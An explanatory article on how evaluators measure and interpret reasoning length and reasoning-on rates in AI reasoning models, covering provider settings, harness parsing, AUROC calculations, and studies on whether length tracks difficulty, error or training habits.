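# Reasoning length and reasoning-on rates as signals in AI evaluations

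## What reasoning length and reasoning-on rate measure

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is often one token, while a rare word is often several. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out reasoning before its final answer. On a mathematics problem, the reasoning may include trial calculations, checks and abandoned approaches, while the answer may be a single line. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers who use the company's GPT models, reports that the reasoning can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem.

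Reasoning length is the number of tokens in the reasoning of one response, and the reasoning-on rate is the share of responses that contain any reasoning. Both are easy to collect, and evaluators infer a good deal from them. Long reasoning may mean that the question was hard or that the model was close to guessing, while missing reasoning may mean that the question was easy or that the test was misconfigured.

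Measuring either reasoning length or the reasoning-on rate requires a boundary between reasoning and answer. A reasoning block is the separately marked part of a response that contains the reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking*, an overview for users of the company's Claude models, shows a response as a list with one or more of these blocks before the answer text (Anthropic and Google both call reasoning "thinking"). Other models write everything into one stream of text, with a tag where the reasoning ends, and the receiving software has to separate the reasoning from the answer. A response can contain several blocks because many current models also reason between calls to tools such as a search engine.

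### One question through a harness

A harness is the software that sends test questions to a model, applies the settings and scores the responses. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, publishes an open-source harness called *Inspect*. Other harnesses include NVIDIA's NeMo Evaluator and the Language Model Evaluation Harness from the research group EleutherAI.

Anthropic uses the question "What is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462?" as an example. In an evaluation, the harness reads this question and its reference answer, 21, from a dataset. It builds a prompt and specifies the model's name, the reasoning mode, and a response limit of, say, 16,000 tokens. The model then writes its reasoning, which in Anthropic's example follows Euclid's algorithm. Dividing 1071 by 462 leaves a remainder of 147, dividing 462 by 147 leaves 21, and 21 divides 147 exactly.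 The model writes the answer text after the reasoning.

When generation ends, the provider attaches a stop reason, a short code for why it ended. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists `end_turn` for a response that ended naturally, `max_tokens` for one that reached the token limit, and `refusal` for one that Claude declined to give. Here the code is `end_turn`.

The harness now scores the answer against 21, usually after removing the reasoning. The reasoning above also contains 147 and 462, and a crude scorer could pick up the wrong number. NVIDIA's *Evaluation of Reasoning Models* explains that most benchmarks expect only the final answer, so NeMo Evaluator removes the reasoning first and can keep statistics on what it removed. EleutherAI added an option to strip reasoning in July 2025, according to the release notes in its *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute's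 *Reasoning* describes how Inspect instead keeps the reasoning, converting each provider's format into one common type of reasoning block and storing it alongside the answer.

Providers count reasoning tokens differently. Anthropic and OpenAI include them in the output total. A sample record in Anthropic's *Steering thinking* has 348 output tokens, 312 of them reasoning, which leaves about 36 for the answer. OpenAI's sample has 1,186 output tokens, 1,024 of them reasoning. Google reports reasoning tokens separately from output tokens for its Gemini models and charges for the sum of the two counts. An evaluator who compares "output tokens" across the three providers without adjusting for this will make Gemini's responses look shorter than they are.

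### The two numbers as formulas

Suppose that a test produces N responses, and let L(i) be the number of reasoning tokens in response i, summed over all its reasoning blocks. L(i) is the reasoning length of that response, and for the whole test:

mean reasoning length = (L(1) + L(2) + … + L(N)) / N

reasoning-on rate = (number of responses with L(i) > 0) / N

Mean reasoning length depends on the reasoning-on rate because a response without reasoning counts as zero. The mean length over all responses equals the reasoning-on rate multiplied by the mean length among responses that contain reasoning.

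In NVIDIA's worked example, 2,860 of 3,672 responses contained reasoning, a rate of about 78%. The model's server returned no token counts, so the harness counted words and found 561,696 in the reasoning. It reports an average of 153 words, which is close to that total divided by all 3,672 responses. Dividing by only the 2,860 responses that contained reasoning gives about 196. If the reported average fell to 120 in the next test, the model might be reasoning more briefly or just less often, and it would be impossible to tell which from the average alone.

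### Five controls that people confuse

The simplest control is an on/off switch. For one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, it is a short command in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the question). For IBM's Granite 3.3, it is a separate parameter. Claude Sonnet 5 accepts the value "disabled". But many recent models have no off position. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 5.5 and every Fable and Mythos model as rejecting "disabled", and the UK AI Security Institute lists GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol as models that always reason. Evaluators can easily miss this when they use a harness. If an evaluator requests "none" for Claude Opus 5.5 in Inspect, Inspect leaves the reasoning field out of the request, and the model still reasons.

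A fixed reasoning budget sets a number of tokens for the reasoning alone, but it isn't a ceiling. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* calls the budget a target, with a minimum of 1,024 tokens, and notes that Claude may stop well short of it; Google warns that Gemini may overshoot or undershoot. Under a fixed budget Claude reasons on every request, so a reasoning-on rate of 100% is not evidence about the questions. Claude models from version 4.7 onwards reject fixed budgets. On most Gemini 2.5 models, a budget of 0 switches reasoning off and a budget of −1 lets the model adjust the amount itself.

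An effort setting is a provider's control, with levels such as low, medium and high, that guides how much reasoning and other work a model does. Anthropic's *Effort* describes it as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Unlike a reasoning budget, it applies to every token in the response, so two runs at different effort settings can differ in their answer text and tool calls as well as their reasoning.

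The names of the effort levels don't mean the same thing across providers either. When no effort is specified, GPT-6 Astra runs at medium, Claude Fable 5.1 at high and Kimi K3 at max, according to the UK AI Security Institute's list of defaults. Inspect offers seven levels and translates them into whatever the provider accepts, which can remove the difference an evaluator meant to test. For Gemini 3 and later, Inspect sends "high", "xhigh" and "max" as the same value. DeepSeek's servers currently run "low" requests to DeepSeek V4 Pro at high effort.

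Adaptive reasoning is a mode in which the model decides for each request whether and how much to reason. It may answer a simple factual question directly, so Anthropic tells programmers not to assume that every turn starts with a reasoning block. The effort setting makes reasoning more or less likely. Anthropic says Claude always reasons at max and xhigh, almost always reasons at high, may skip reasoning for simple queries at medium, and skips it for simple tasks at low.

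These descriptions are too loose for an evaluator to take a rate from them. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, Amazon's guide to the Claude models it hosts, uses "almost always" for high effort in its text but "always" in its table. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models treat the effort setting as a ceiling, as the UK AI Security Institute notes, and may produce zero reasoning tokens on a prompt they judge easy, even at higher effort. In cases like these, the reasoning-on rate can vary from question to question, so it might carry information about the questions.

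The token limit is the maximum number of tokens a response may use, counting both reasoning and answer, after which generation stops. Natural length is the length a response would reach without a limit. A response with a natural length of 20,000 tokens stops at 16,000 under a limit of 16,000, possibly before the answer has begun. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and answer when first trying its models. The truncation rate is the share of responses that the limit cuts off. Any average length should be reported with this rate, because cut-off responses distort both the scores and the lengths. NeMo Evaluator counts how often reasoning started and how often it finished. In NVIDIA's example both counts were 2,860, so the limit had interrupted none of the reasoning.

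### Why evaluators record them

Reasoning length directly accounts for a large part of the price of a test, because providers bill reasoning tokens as output tokens even when they don't return the text.

The reasoning-on rate also serves as a manipulation check, a test of whether changing a setting changed what the evaluator intended. If an evaluator compares a model's scores with reasoning on and with reasoning off, but the reasoning-on rate is 100% in both conditions, the comparison can't show the effect of turning reasoning off. NVIDIA's *Reasoning Parsing*, the documentation for software that separates reasoning from answers, warns that models which ignore the switch may still produce reasoning. Reasoning can also be off when the evaluator expects it to be on. If a programmer changes the reasoning mode partway through a series of tool calls, Anthropic's servers switch reasoning off for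 that request without an error message. Anthropic advises looking for reasoning blocks in the response to detect this. The check should use blocks and token counts rather than readable text, since many Claude models by default return a block with its text removed.

Some evaluators want to measure how hard a model worked on a task. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that the UK AI Security Institute increasingly supplements pass rates with analyses of transcripts, the logs of what a model wrote and did, to catch problems that would undermine claims about what the model can do. Reasoning length can be part of such an analysis. If a model fails fifty tasks after a few dozen tokens of reasoning on each, an evaluator has reason to ask whether the test drew out its full ability. But tokens are a rough proxy for work, since one model may use a hundred of them on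 a step that another writes in ten.

Treating reasoning length as a measure of difficulty is a bolder interpretation, and the providers encourage it. Google says that Gemini models by default adjust their reasoning to the complexity of the request, and OpenAI says that its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks. Neither company includes a measurement with its statement. Both describe how they expect their models to behave on average, which doesn't show that a long response to a particular question means the question is hard.

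The last interpretation is that reasoning length reflects the model's confidence. If a model reasons longer when it is unsure, its longer responses should be wrong more often, and an evaluator could use length to flag doubtful answers without knowing the correct ones. Evaluators usually score such a signal by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a random wrong answer has longer reasoning than a random right one. A value of 1 means that every wrong answer has longer reasoning than every right one, and 0.5 is chance. A value below 0.5 means that right answers tend to have longer reasoning.

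Five runs are enough to show how the AUROC is calculated. Two end in wrong answers, with reasoning of 9,000 and 5,000 tokens, and three end in right answers, with reasoning of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives six pairs. The wrong answer has the longer reasoning, as expected, in every pair except 5,000 against 6,000, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

AUROC depends only on how the runs rank by length, so it would be the same if the longest run had taken 90,000 tokens. It also doesn't set a threshold for flagging runs. Flagging every run above 4,500 tokens catches both wrong answers and one right answer, while a threshold of 7,000 catches only one wrong answer and no right ones.

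The same calculation works for the presence of reasoning, but a yes/no signal produces ties, and each tie counts as half a pair. Suppose that in a different set of five runs, both wrong answers and two of the three right ones have reasoning. Two pairs are then in the expected order and four are tied, which gives (2 + 4 × ½)/6, or 0.67. Neither figure would mean much in practice with so few runs, since reversing a single pair in the first example changes the result by 0.17.

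## The case for reading length as difficulty or doubt

A reasoning model generates tokens until it produces a marker that ends its reasoning or reaches a limit, so the length isn't fixed in advance. The reasoning should therefore be longer when a question takes more steps to solve, or when the model runs into a contradiction and starts again. On this view, an evaluator can infer difficulty or doubt from the token count without asking the model.

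Researchers have repeatedly found that models reason longer on harder questions and that wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning than right ones. But most of these comparisons are between different questions, which limits what an evaluator can infer from them about any single response.

### Harder questions draw longer reasoning

Testing this requires a measure of difficulty. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, calculated one for each of the 820 problems in Meta's Grounded Integration Measure, a benchmark whose problems need mostly everyday knowledge but several kinds of reasoning at once. One is the old puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, with added weight limits that rule out the textbook solution. The researchers collected scores from 53 test configurations, nearly all of them a particular model at a particular reasoning level. They then fitted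 a model from item response theory, a statistical method common in standardised human testing, which places test-takers and questions on one scale:

log-odds of the score = a(j) × (θ(i) − b(j)) + judge's leniency + error

Here θ(i) is the ability of configuration i, b(j) is the difficulty of problem j, and a(j) describes how sharply the problem separates strong configurations from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the log-odds are zero, and a judge of average leniency should give half marks.

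Patel and colleagues plotted the average number of tokens spent on each problem against the problem's difficulty, b(j). Token use rose roughly exponentially, so each equal step up in difficulty multiplied it by about the same factor. They report this for essentially every model, whatever its family or reasoning level.

The curve is weaker evidence than it looks. The token count includes the question as well as the response, and problems labelled "document understanding" cluster at the hard end, so longer questions may account for some of the rise. The argument is also somewhat circular, because a problem receives a high b(j) when the tested models score poorly on it. The curve therefore shows that models write more on the problems they tend to fail. A measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the models' scores would be more convincing.

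Human solving time is one such measure. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, timed 120 people on 160 short puzzles, 40 per person. Each puzzle gives the beginning and end of a story, and the participant picks the more plausible of two explanations for what happened in between. In one puzzle, a man works at a renaissance fair, and at the end "they" had to pretend that something was part of the act. The better explanation is that his phone rang during a performance. Arthur chose these puzzles because they have no logical form that reveals how hard they are. In formal logic, a model could have learned which forms of argument are difficult and could write more whenever one appears, without really searching for the answer.

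People took longer on longer puzzles (correlation 0.67), and longer prompts might also lengthen a model's reasoning. Arthur therefore removed the part of human time and reasoning tokens that prompt length predicts, then correlated the remainders. Across seven reasoning models, the correlation ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B. At 0.55, reasoning tokens account for about 30% of the remaining variation in human times, or 35% of what any predictor could explain given the noise in those times. The correlations didn't change significantly when Arthur kept only correct answers from both people and models. A tendency to write more when failing therefore can't explain the result, which makes it more useful than the GIM curve.

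Arthur also found that the length of a single run is a noisy measure. The main results used temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token, and GPT-OSS-20B's correlation was 0.41. At its recommended temperature, the model samples among probable tokens, so repeated runs differ. The correlation was 0.55 when length was averaged over 25 of these runs. On a typical puzzle, a run one standard deviation above the middle was about 50% longer than one at the middle.

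The effect of training a model to reason is less clear. DeepSeek-V3, which lacks such training and which Arthur prompted to think step by step, had the weakest correlation, at 0.20. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, had a correlation of 0.33, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Arthur's design follows a 2025 study by Andrea de Varda and colleagues, who found that DeepSeek-R1's token counts tracked human response times both within and across seven kinds of reasoning task. Several critics replied that such correlations don't show that models and brains work in similar ways. That matters little to an evaluator, who only needs length to rise with difficulty. Another critic, Yueqing Hu, questioned whether the written reasoning is a valid measure of thinking effort. Arthur partly answers this by showing that the correlation for GPT-OSS-20B was similar at low and high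 effort settings (0.34 and 0.30).

### Wrong answers tend to be longer

Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested whether length could serve as a confidence score. They used four reasoning models with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), all made by further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on reasoning. Because the models came from one family, the researchers could compare them with a Qwen model that had not had this training. Each model answered up to 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets, including medical exams, trivia, school science and predictions of people's income from census data.

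The prompts also asked each model to state its confidence as a phrase such as "highly likely", as a number from 0 to 100, or as a number attached to each of its five best guesses. Devic and colleagues could then compare reasoning length with stated confidence. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the ten datasets and three prompts.

| Model | Length | Stated confidence | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|
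| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (no reasoning training) | 0.601 | 0.685 | 0.684 |
| iw-SFT | 0.732 | 0.725 | 0.762 |
| OpenThinker2 | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.772 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.715 | 0.726 | 0.756 |
| R1-Distill | 0.672 | 0.698 | 0.731 |

In the reasoning models, length did about as well as stated confidence. The two signals overlapped only partly, and adding them on a common scale beat either one alone in 110 of 120 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. Length also works when the prompt doesn't ask for confidence, so evaluators can compute it from existing runs. With a prompt that asked only for an answer, OpenThinker2's average was 0.735, against 0.738 with the numerical confidence prompt.

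At an average AUROC of 0.75, the right answer still has the longer reasoning in one pair in four, and results vary widely between datasets. AUROC for the four reasoning models ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 on TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions, but only from 0.55 to 0.64 on SuperGPQA, which contains graduate-level questions, fewer than half of which the models answered correctly. Devic and colleagues warn that length may perform poorly where accuracy is very low. They also caution that some of the findings may be peculiar to the Qwen family, since all their models descend from it.

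Studies of other models have also found that wrong answers tend to be longer. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median wrong response on four benchmarks was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median right one. The two sets of lengths overlapped substantially, so a long response was poor evidence that any particular answer was wrong. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found a much stronger signal on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, where length predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 across eight models.

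The MATH-500 result also contradicts part of what Devic and colleagues concluded. They had seen the AUROC rise from 0.60 to about 0.7 with reasoning training and inferred that this training creates the signal. On MATH-500, models with reasoning training averaged 0.872 and models without it averaged 0.878. The highest score belonged to Gemma-3-27B, which had none. The researchers had registered the opposite prediction in advance and recorded it as a failure. Their explanation is that length needs a task on which lengths really vary. This is plausible for mathematics, where one problem may take a line and another a page, but it also suggests that the high AUROCs may have more to do with the problems than with the models' doubts. (The signal weakened in all eight models when the researchers applied it to a benchmark other than the one they had fitted it on.)

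The pattern also has exceptions. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), which tested models on finding causes and effects in documents, most models did slightly better when they reasoned for longer. Claude Opus 4.5's average score rose from 0.50 in the quarter of responses with the shortest reasoning to 0.58 in the quarter with the longest. The error bars were large, and the correlation between length and score was statistically significant for only two models. *SELFDOUBT*, which proposes a rival signal based on the wording of the reasoning, describes length as an inconsistent signal across models.

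#### Why an unsure model might write more

Devic and colleagues offer a mechanism. At every step, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Often one token gets nearly all the probability, but when many are plausible, the distribution has high entropy. The researchers call a token a "forking token" if entropy tends to be high at the points where that token appears. Typical examples are "maybe", "perhaps" and "wait". In two of the reasoning models, the correlation between a response's length and its number of forking tokens was well above 0.8 on the median dataset.

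Counting only the words on a fixed list of six ("maybe", "perhaps", "possibly", "considering", "however" and "or") works about as well as counting all the tokens. When the prompt asked for confidence as a phrase, OpenThinker2's average AUROC was 0.734 for the word count, against 0.743 for length. This fits the idea that a model writes more because it keeps reaching points where it could go several ways. The result doesn't prove that idea, since a longer text contains more of almost any common word, including "or".

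Measuring the density of hedging words avoids that problem. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared this density in right and wrong attempts, holding the puzzle, the model and the length of the reasoning constant. On H-ARC, a set of visual grid puzzles, wrong attempts contained about 0.4 more hedges per 1,000 characters than right ones. On a second set of tasks, the difference was in the same direction but well within the noise. So there is some evidence that a model's wording reflects doubt independently of length, but it comes from one set of puzzles.

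The training formula can accidentally favor long wrong answers, but that can't fully explain the link between length and error. GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, has the model write several responses to a question and reinforces the better ones. It divides each response's reward or penalty by the response's length, which penalizes long wrong answers less per token and rewards short right answers more. Devic and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division. The average AUROC of length rose with both, from 0.558 before training to 0.585 with GRPO and 0.591 with Dr. GRPO, though neither gain is large.

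### Different problems and repeated runs of one problem

All of these AUROCs come from comparing pairs of responses, one wrong and one right. If the two responses answer different problems, the wrong one may be longer only because its problem is harder. This effect can be very large, even with only two problems.

Suppose a model attempts an easy problem and a hard problem 100 times each. On the easy problem, it uses about 1,000 tokens per run and gets 90 runs right. On the hard problem, it uses about 8,000 tokens per run and gets 30 right. Suppose also that within each problem, length doesn't predict whether a run is right, so a run of 8,200 tokens on the hard problem is as likely to be right as a run of 7,800.

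| | Right | Wrong | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 90 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Hard problem | 30 | 70 | 8,000 |
| Average length, pooled | 2,750 | 7,125 | |

In the pooled data, wrong answers are on average more than two and a half times as long as right ones. There are 80 × 120 = 9,600 pairs of a wrong and a right answer. In 6,300 of them, the wrong answer is to the hard problem and the right one is to the easy problem, so the wrong answer is longer. In 300, the wrong answer is to the easy problem and the right one is to the hard problem, so the wrong answer is shorter. The remaining 3,000 pairs compare two runs of the same problem, and the wrong answer is longer in half of these by chance. The AUROC is therefore (6,300 + 1,500)/9,600, or 0.81.

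This is higher than any average Devic and colleagues reported, yet it comes from a model whose reasoning length carries no information about whether a given run went wrong. Pooling can even reverse the relationship between length and error, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. If right answers were the longer ones in 70% of same-problem pairs, the pooled AUROC would still be 0.75, which would suggest that longer reasoning indicates a wrong answer.

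Pooling several models has the same effect as pooling problems. The ratios in *U-Space* combine three models, and the distribution of lengths on TriviaQA has a second peak because the models typically write different amounts. If the wordiest model also made the most mistakes, wrong answers would be longer on average even if length didn't predict errors within any one model.

Devic and colleagues ran nearly all their models at temperature 0 and scored one answer per question. Their AUROCs therefore compare only responses to different questions, and can't show whether a longer response to a given question is more likely to be wrong.

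The researchers checked whether difficulty explained the signal. OpenThinker2 answered 10,000 problems from DeepMath, a mathematics dataset in which a language model had graded each problem for difficulty. The right answers grew longer with each step up in difficulty, which is further evidence for reading length as difficulty. The AUROC of length stayed above 0.5 within every level, so difficulty as DeepMath grades it can't account for the whole signal. But two problems with the same grade may differ greatly in difficulty for OpenThinker2, and the researchers note that a different measure of difficulty might track length more closely.

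The token limit could also have inflated their figures, though it probably isn't the main reason for the result, at least for OpenThinker2. The main runs stopped at 4,096 tokens, and a response cut off before giving its answer would be both very long and wrong, regardless of the model's uncertainty. In a later experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens, OpenThinker2's average AUROC was 0.728, almost the same as before, although the temperature had also changed.

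#### Wrong runs of the same problem

*ShorterBetter* (2025) makes the comparison needed in the two-problem example. Two small reasoning models, versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, answered 150 mathematics problems ten times each. The problems came from five collections, 30 from each. For each problem, the researchers compared the average length of the wrong responses with that of the right ones, leaving out problems where all ten responses were right or all ten were wrong.

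On average, wrong responses were longer than correct responses to the same problem, by 5,541 tokens for the smaller model and 5,910 for the larger one. Differences in difficulty between problems therefore can't explain these gaps. This is the best evidence here that length is informative about an individual run, but it covers only two small models from early 2025, both working on mathematics.

An average gap of this size doesn't show how often a wrong run is longer. For example, a problem might have seven right responses of 3,000 tokens each and three wrong ones of 3,000, 3,000 and 20,000. The wrong responses are 5,667 tokens longer on average, about the gap that *ShorterBetter* reports, but only one of them is longer than the right ones, and the AUROC is 0.67. The 20,000-token response may have been stuck in a loop. Flagging it would be useful, but length wouldn't distinguish the other two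 errors from the right responses. The gap also doesn't show whether the mistake causes the extra reasoning or results from it.

To choose which of 1,000 answers to check by hand, an evaluator can compare reasoning length across different questions. This is enough because harder questions lead to both longer reasoning and more wrong answers. When choosing the best of ten answers to one question, length helps only if it differs between right and wrong answers to that same question. Any claim that a particular run was long because the model's reasoning had gone off track also requires a comparison within the same question.

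### What response times add in human testing

Psychologists faced the same problem when computerised tests began recording how long people spend on each question. Two candidates may both solve 15 questions out of 20, with one taking half as long as the other, so time contains information that the score leaves out. But a slow answer may come from a slow person or a demanding question, and the raw time doesn't distinguish the two.

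In 2007 the statistician Wim van der Linden set out a framework that models accuracy and time together. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) adapts this approach to language models, with reasoning length in place of seconds. Models of this kind have two linked equations, which in simplified form are:

probability that model i answers question j correctly = Φ(a(j) × θ(i) − d(j))

log L(i, j) = β(j) − τ(i) + e(i, j)

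The first equation is another version of item response theory. θ(i) is again ability, d(j) sets how hard the question is, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The second equation describes the reasoning length L(i, j). β(j) is the question's typical reasoning length, τ(i) is the model's "speed", meaning how briefly it tends to write, and e(i, j) is whatever remains. The equation uses logarithms because a few responses are usually far longer than the rest.

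Suppose models typically use 8,000 tokens on a question, and one model tends to use half as many as others. Its expected length on that question is then 4,000 tokens. A run of 6,000 would be short compared with the other models' runs, but it is 50% longer than expected for this model on this question, and e(i, j) measures that excess.

The framework links the equations by allowing ability and speed to correlate across models. If more able models tend to write more on the same questions, how much a model writes is also some evidence of its ability. *Latency-Response Theory Model* uses this to estimate ability more precisely than from answers alone, which could help when a test has few questions. If ability and speed were unrelated, length would add nothing to the estimate.

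Van der Linden's framework is a good precedent for using length to measure models and questions, but a weaker one for using it to catch errors. It assumes that once ability, speed and the question are accounted for, the residual e(i, j) is unrelated to whether the answer is right. The gap in *ShorterBetter* suggests that this assumption fails for at least two reasoning models, whose wrong runs were longer than their right ones on the same problem. An evaluator who flags individual runs as doubtful relies on that residual, whereas the GIM curve, Arthur's correlations and much of the pooled evidence on wrong answers could come from the question term β(j) alone.

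## The case that length reflects training and style

The question term β(j) doesn't explain why some questions draw longer reasoning than others. A hard question may need more steps, but the model may also have learned from its training examples that questions of this kind have long solutions. Sceptics think training explains most of the variation. They think length follows difficulty on familiar questions because it did so in the training examples, and that on unfamiliar questions it mostly reflects habit.

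Researchers can test two predictions of the sceptics' view. The link between length and difficulty should disappear on questions unlike the training data, and further training should be able to change how much a model writes without making its answers worse.

### Mazes with a known difficulty

Human solving times and item response theory only estimate difficulty. *Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) used a task whose difficulty can be measured exactly. Each problem is a 30 by 30 grid with some cells blocked by walls, and the model must give a route from a start cell to a goal cell.

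A*, a standard search algorithm, solves these mazes. It keeps a list of cells to explore next. For each cell, it adds up the steps taken from the start and the steps that would remain if there were no walls. It explores the cell with the lowest total, adds that cell's free neighbours to the list, and repeats until it reaches the goal. The researchers made the program print a short record whenever it listed or explored a cell, and defined difficulty as the number of these operations. In their example, the goal is four steps away across open ground, and A* takes 25 operations to reach it. A long dead end pointing towards the goal would add many more, because A* would explore it before trying another route.

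The researchers generated 500,000 mazes with Wilson's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two open cells. They trained a model to read a maze, write out the operations of an A* search and then give the route. The model used a small Qwen architecture with about 380 million parameters, but it started from random weights and was trained only on these mazes. It solved 80% of 1,000 new Wilson mazes.

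They then tried other kinds of grid. On 100 grids with no obstacles between start and goal, the easiest problems possible, the model solved only five. Its reasoning was often far longer than the A* trace and sometimes ran to the 32,000-token limit without producing a route. In a fuller account of the maze experiments, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, report how closely the length of the model's reasoning followed the length of the A* trace:

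| Test mazes | Solved | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson (as in training) | 79.9% | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Searchformer-style | 0% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Rank correlation compares only the order of the lengths. On Wilson mazes it was almost perfect, and the much lower ordinary correlation probably comes from a few extremely long traces. In Searchformer-style mazes, named after an earlier project, walls cover a random 30% to 50% of the grid and several routes may exist. On these mazes the correlation disappeared. Palod and colleagues conclude that length depends on how far a problem is from the training data, not on how much computation it requires.

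The "Solved" column weakens that conclusion. The link vanished on mazes that the model never solved, and if a model can't search a maze at all, the length of its search can't vary with difficulty. Unfamiliar mazes that the model can solve would be a better test. A second model, trained on Searchformer-style mazes, comes closer to that test because it solved between 20% and 62% of each of five kinds of maze. Its rank correlation across all five was 0.51, so some of the link remained when the model could still solve some of the mazes.

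Overlong traces on the open grids almost always came with wrong answers, even though the grids were not hard. The maze studies are therefore evidence against using length to measure difficulty, but not against using it to flag errors.

### How far the mazes speak for large models

A maze model learns by copying the output of one algorithm. Large reasoning models first learn from a vast range of text, and many then go through reinforcement learning, which reinforces their successful attempts at problems. Few evaluation questions are likely to be as foreign to them as a new type of maze is to a model trained on only one type. But outsiders can't check this because they don't have the training data, which is why Valmeekam and colleagues chose small models.

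One of their experiments does bear on large models, because it tests what reasoning text needs to contain to help. They shuffled the training traces so that each maze was paired with the A* trace of a different maze, which made trace length unrelated to the maze's difficulty. A model trained on the shuffled traces solved 83.3% of new Wilson mazes, compared with 79.9% for the model trained on correct traces and 10% for a model trained on routes without traces.

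Reinforcement learning with GRPO didn't make the traces match the mazes. After this training, the model trained on shuffled traces reached 99.5%, but none of its correct answers came with a valid trace. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, on the same kinds of data and report largely consistent results.

So a model can benefit from writing a trace even when neither its content nor its length has anything to do with the problem. This is a strong reason not to assume that length reflects difficulty just because reasoning improves scores. It doesn't rule out a link between length and difficulty in any particular large model. Arthur's moderate correlations with human solving time are more direct evidence, and they support a link.

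### How training sets length

Reinforcement learning for reasoning models usually rewards only the final answer. If long attempts succeed more often than short ones on hard problems, this will also reinforce length on those problems. Palod and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that, because nothing in the reward depends on the reasoning, there is little reason to expect length to adapt to the problem. But the reward doesn't penalise unnecessary text, so a model can keep any wordy habits it started with.

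Developers can add a penalty for length. A simple version is:

reward = C − λ × L

Here C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the reasoning length in thousands of tokens, and λ is the penalty the developer sets for each thousand. Suppose that 5,000 tokens of extra checking would raise the chance of success from 40% to 60% on one question and from 93% to 97% on another. If λ is 0.02, the penalty for the checking is 0.10. That is less than the 0.20 the checking adds to the expected value of C on the harder question, but more than the 0.04 it adds on the easier one, so the trained model should reason for longer on the harder question. If λ is 0.05, the penalty is 0.25, which is more than the gain on either question, so both get short reasoning.

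The questions and the benefit of checking are the same in both cases. Only λ differs, and that changes whether an evaluator can tell from length which question is harder. If a developer raises λ between two versions of a model, the new version will write less on every question, and an evaluator could easily misread the drop as a sign that the questions have become easier for it.

Other methods limit length without an explicit length penalty. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes Group Filtered Policy Optimization, which filters out longer responses during reinforcement learning, as a way to curb length inflation.

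#### Copying another model's reasoning

Developers often train a model on reasoning from a stronger model, and the trained model may then copy the length and layout of those examples. *m2sv* (Shin, Buriek and Molybog, 2026) provides an example with a benchmark of street photographs. The model sees a photograph taken at a road junction and a map of that junction with several labelled directions, and must work out which way the camera was pointing.

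The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images, on about 4,400 correct traces written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The published sample trace has a fixed layout in which it describes the photograph, goes through the options on the map, and then concludes. Accuracy rose from 34.3% to 39.8%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 43.9%.

Shin and colleagues timed people on 200 of the problems and split the problems into easy, medium and hard thirds by median response time. Gemini 3 Pro wrote more on each harder third. The two trained versions of Qwen3-VL-8B wrote much less than the original, and nearly the same amount on every third. They were more accurate than the original, but how much they wrote gave almost no information about a problem's difficulty, as the sceptics would predict.

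However, the original Qwen3-VL-8B also wrote long traces that were not reliably longer on harder problems. Training shortened the traces a lot, but there was no clear link between length and difficulty for it to remove. The trained model also remained weak at the task, on which guessing would score about 31% and eight attentive human annotators averaged 72%. A model that was good at the task and wrote the same amount on every problem would be stronger evidence.

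*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) cites earlier work by Hu and colleagues on distillation, which is training a student model on a teacher's responses. The average correlation between reasoning length and human response time was 0.64 in teachers trained by reinforcement learning and 0.34 in their students. The students still wrote long reasoning, but its length was a poorer guide than the teachers' to which problems people find hard.

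Length can evidently still be a useful signal after distillation. Both models in *ShorterBetter* were distilled, and their wrong runs were longer than their right ones.

### When the effort setting changes and length doesn't

Hu and Wang also directly tested whether length depends on the effort setting. They gave six reasoning tasks to GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, two OpenAI models that anyone can download and run, at low, medium and high effort. As a manipulation check, they divided the average reasoning length at high effort by the average at low effort. On arithmetic the ratio was about 1.0 for both models, meaning that the high setting produced practically no more reasoning than the low one.

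They conclude that the effort setting acts as an upper limit, while training determines how much reasoning each problem gets below that limit. This fits the sceptics' claim that length is a trained habit. It also complicates comparisons of high and low effort on easy questions, because the two conditions may be nearly identical.

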